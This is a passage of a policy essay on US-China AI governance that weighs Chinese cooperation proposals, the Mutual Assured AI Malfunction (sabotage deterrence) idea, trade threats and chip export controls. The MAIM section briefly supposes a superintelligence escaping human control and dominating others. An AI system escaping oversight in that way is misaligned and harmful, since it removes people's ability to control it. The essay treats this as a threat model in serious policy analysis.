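China's leaders are more enthusiastic in public about international rules for AI than Trump is. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Li warned that AI might become limited to a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology with other countries, especially developing ones. In this view, governing AI includes helping poorer countries obtain it as well as making it safe.

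Many governments share that priority. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that in consultations for a United Nations dialogue in 2026, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups ranked safety first. The United States took part only at the working level. At a conference in Shanghai that July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

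After the September summit, an official spokesperson confirmed that China was willing to continue the government dialogue, as Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported. The official statements from the two autumn summits neither reject nor offer a slowdown. Xi's support for human control is some evidence against the claim that China cares only about winning, but it doesn't show that he would hold back a Chinese lab. A country that is behind in AI also has an obvious reason to favor limits on the country that is ahead.

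Chinese commentary is much more suspicious. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also predicted, correctly, that American controls would tighten further. According to the headline on Qi's Global Times article, there is no "real conflict" between Americans who want to slow down and those who reject a moratorium. Stan's report said that Beijing views Amodei's plan as a "Cold War script". The common charge is that both American camps want to keep China behind, and that talk of safety is one more way to contain it.

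Amodei's essay gives this charge some support, because it combined a slowdown with tighter controls on China and left agreements with authoritarian states to a third step. If everything went as he hoped, China would still be behind at the end. The charge does not fit other proposals well, since the labs' employees asked for an international effort and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give China a veto.

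In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls a private discussion in Beijing that shows another source of distrust. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear cooperation, and a Chinese participant answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse, but anyone who connects the two will scrutinize an American offer of mutual restraint.

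State media answer to the Communist Party, but they also write for readers at home, and their articles are not the government's negotiating position. Whatever commentators thought of Amodei's essay, Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue two weeks after he published it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If neither government trusts the other enough to sign a strict agreement, fear might still restrain them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return.

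Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether or not the rival controlled it, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or the system might escape control and do so itself. A state that saw such a project nearing success would try to stop it. It could start with spying, then have hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data center's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data center. A government that expected this would have little reason to begin such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrent already exists, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to disrupt.

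"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments make deterrence based on threats to sabotage rival AI projects more stable. They would state in advance what they would attack and how, build the largest data centers far from cities, and allow enough inspection to show that ordinary commercial AI is not a bid for dominance. The paper also recommends keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states.

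Sabotage deters mainly by denying the prize, while a nuclear counterattack deters by punishing the attempt, so sabotage has to be very likely to succeed. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If m is the chance that sabotage stops it, the project is worth trying when 100(1 − m) is greater than 10, so m must be at least 90 percent to deter the state. If the prize is worth only 20, 50 percent is enough. People who think superintelligence would be decisive should therefore expect it to be the hardest kind of project to deter with sabotage.

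If each attack independently has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project for good, two attacks have an 84 percent chance and three have a 94 percent chance. But the saboteur needs early warning and time to make several attempts, and recursive self-improvement might leave time for only one.

The saboteur also has to see the project, which conflicts with the security that Parrack and others want American labs to adopt. Better protection against theft makes a slowdown safer for the leader, but it also makes a lab's work harder for China to see or disrupt. A well-guarded data center could look like the start of a secret bid, and an attack on it would not erase copies of a model stored elsewhere.

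Thresholds are harder to define for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. Both sides would recognize a missile launch, whereas AI improves gradually. If the threshold were "AI doing AI research", several American labs would already have crossed it. Too low a threshold would make ordinary business a target, and too high a threshold might allow an attack only after it could no longer work. The draft treaty also permits attacks as a last resort, but it at least specifies the size of training run that members have agreed to ban.

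Sabotage could easily lead to a wider conflict. An American data center may serve hospitals and banks as well as a lab's researchers, and bombing one would be an act of war. Even a hidden attack is risky, because the victim might blame the wrong state or mistake an accident for sabotage. If each side expects the other to strike eventually, each has a reason to strike first. The September channel could help by letting one government deny an attack or explain an accident, though a government that had just been attacked might not believe the denial.

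MAIM makes unilateral restraint look less dangerous. A country that paused could still try to protect itself by having its intelligence services sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, much as the countries that showed restraint first in the Cold War still had nuclear weapons to protect them. But sabotage is a much weaker safeguard than a nuclear arsenal, because it has to work in time and without starting a war. Avoiding a race, as Katzke and Futerman recommend, seems safer than relying on sabotage to stop one.

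### Throttling trade

Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, would threaten China's trade instead. They expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, so the threat has to come with an offer that China could prefer to racing.

The offer matters as much as the threat, because a more generous deal can work with a smaller or less credible threat. Suppose China expects racing to be worth 6, a deal that fixes it in second place to be worth 2, and a deal that lets it catch up to be worth 5. For China to prefer the first deal to racing, the threatened loss of trade must be greater than 4. For the second deal, the loss need only be greater than 1. If China believes there is only a one-in-four chance that Washington would carry out its threat, these thresholds rise to 16 and 4.

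What a deal limits also affects whether the United States stays ahead. The American lead remains if both countries agree to improve their models at half the usual speed, but if they agree to cap capability, American labs wait at the cap while Chinese labs catch up. Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader shares older discoveries but keeps the gap constant, might therefore fail for the reason Salib and Goldstein give.

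A common ceiling would end the United States' lead in models but not, at first, its lead in computing power. Both countries might accept that. But China could reasonably ask whether a permanent shortage of chips would still leave it behind.

The threat is also expensive to carry out. Americans would pay more for many goods, and exporters would lose customers. China could also respond by holding back its own exports, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs with controls on rare earths, metals that industry needs for magnets and electronics. A year later the White House was still trying to restore shipments to what it considered appropriate levels, Fortune reported. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade had already helped persuade Washington to loosen its chip controls.

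Throttling would also conflict with the two leaders' efforts on trade. At their previous meetings they agreed to work on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods and to extend their trade truce until January 10, 2027. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks the two sides may start with easier subjects such as farm goods to build trust. Trump would have to risk those trade gains for an AI agreement that he has shown little sign of wanting. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States did not want to decouple from China, which makes a threat to do so less believable.

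Still, the proposal has an advantage over sabotage because a government can reduce trade gradually and restore it later, and nobody is likely to mistake a tariff for the start of a war. The proposal would suit a time when an accident had frightened both governments and they mainly disagreed about the terms of a deal.

### Whether access restrictions help or hinder a deal

The strongest reason to treat restrictions as a bargaining asset is that China wants some of what they withhold. Racing is harder with few chips, so a Chinese government that cannot expect to win may prefer a deal, especially if signing would bring more computing power. Beall also thinks Trump "has the cards" for an agreement. Roussel and colleagues expect the side that is behind to be reluctant to pause, and a promise to relax the controls could offset that reluctance. A president who lifted every restriction before talks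 began would need something else to offer.

But restrictions also confirm the suspicion that Americans want to hold China down. China has to wonder whether any AI agreement would leave the controls in place. Washington strengthened them three days before a summit that was supposed to advance cooperation, and the day after the summit Bessent insisted that American labs must maintain their lead. He said this competition had nothing to do with the understanding on military AI. That may be true of a statement that doesn't require either side to give anything up, but a deal on pacing would limit the same competition that the controls are meant to help America win.

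The controls have not prevented every agreement. The incident channel and the dialogue came about while the controls were in force, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead after the new rule. Beijing may have negotiated partly because of the pressure, but it also had other reasons to want a channel. So far the evidence shows only that the two countries can agree on small steps that demand little of either while restrictions are in place.

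Their value as an asset can also disappear. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought those chips were probably many years behind. The National Interest article criticized Washington for offering the H200 for little in return, and said China did not even want it. The United States gains nothing from a concession China does not want, and it did not ask for restraint in AI in return for this one. China would find chip-making machines more attractive, since it still cannot make the most advanced ones, but they would permanently help it escape American pressure.

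Access to rented computing power may be the best thing for Washington to trade. It could let Chinese labs use American-owned data centers for as long as they kept to an agreement, and cut them off if they did not. The data centers' owners could see how much computing the labs used, though not easily what it was for. Washington would have no such control over chips once they were sold, let alone over chipmaking machines. The November rule has just restricted this kind of access, so Washington could now offer to restore it.

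China would have little reason to rely on that offer if it expected the next president or a new rule to withdraw it. A restriction is useful for bargaining only if the other side knows what would end it and believes that keeping its promises would be enough. Washington has not publicly named any limit on AI development that China could accept in return for relief from the controls. Until it does, the controls serve mainly to keep China behind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but tariffs and the trade truce are likely to take up much of their time.
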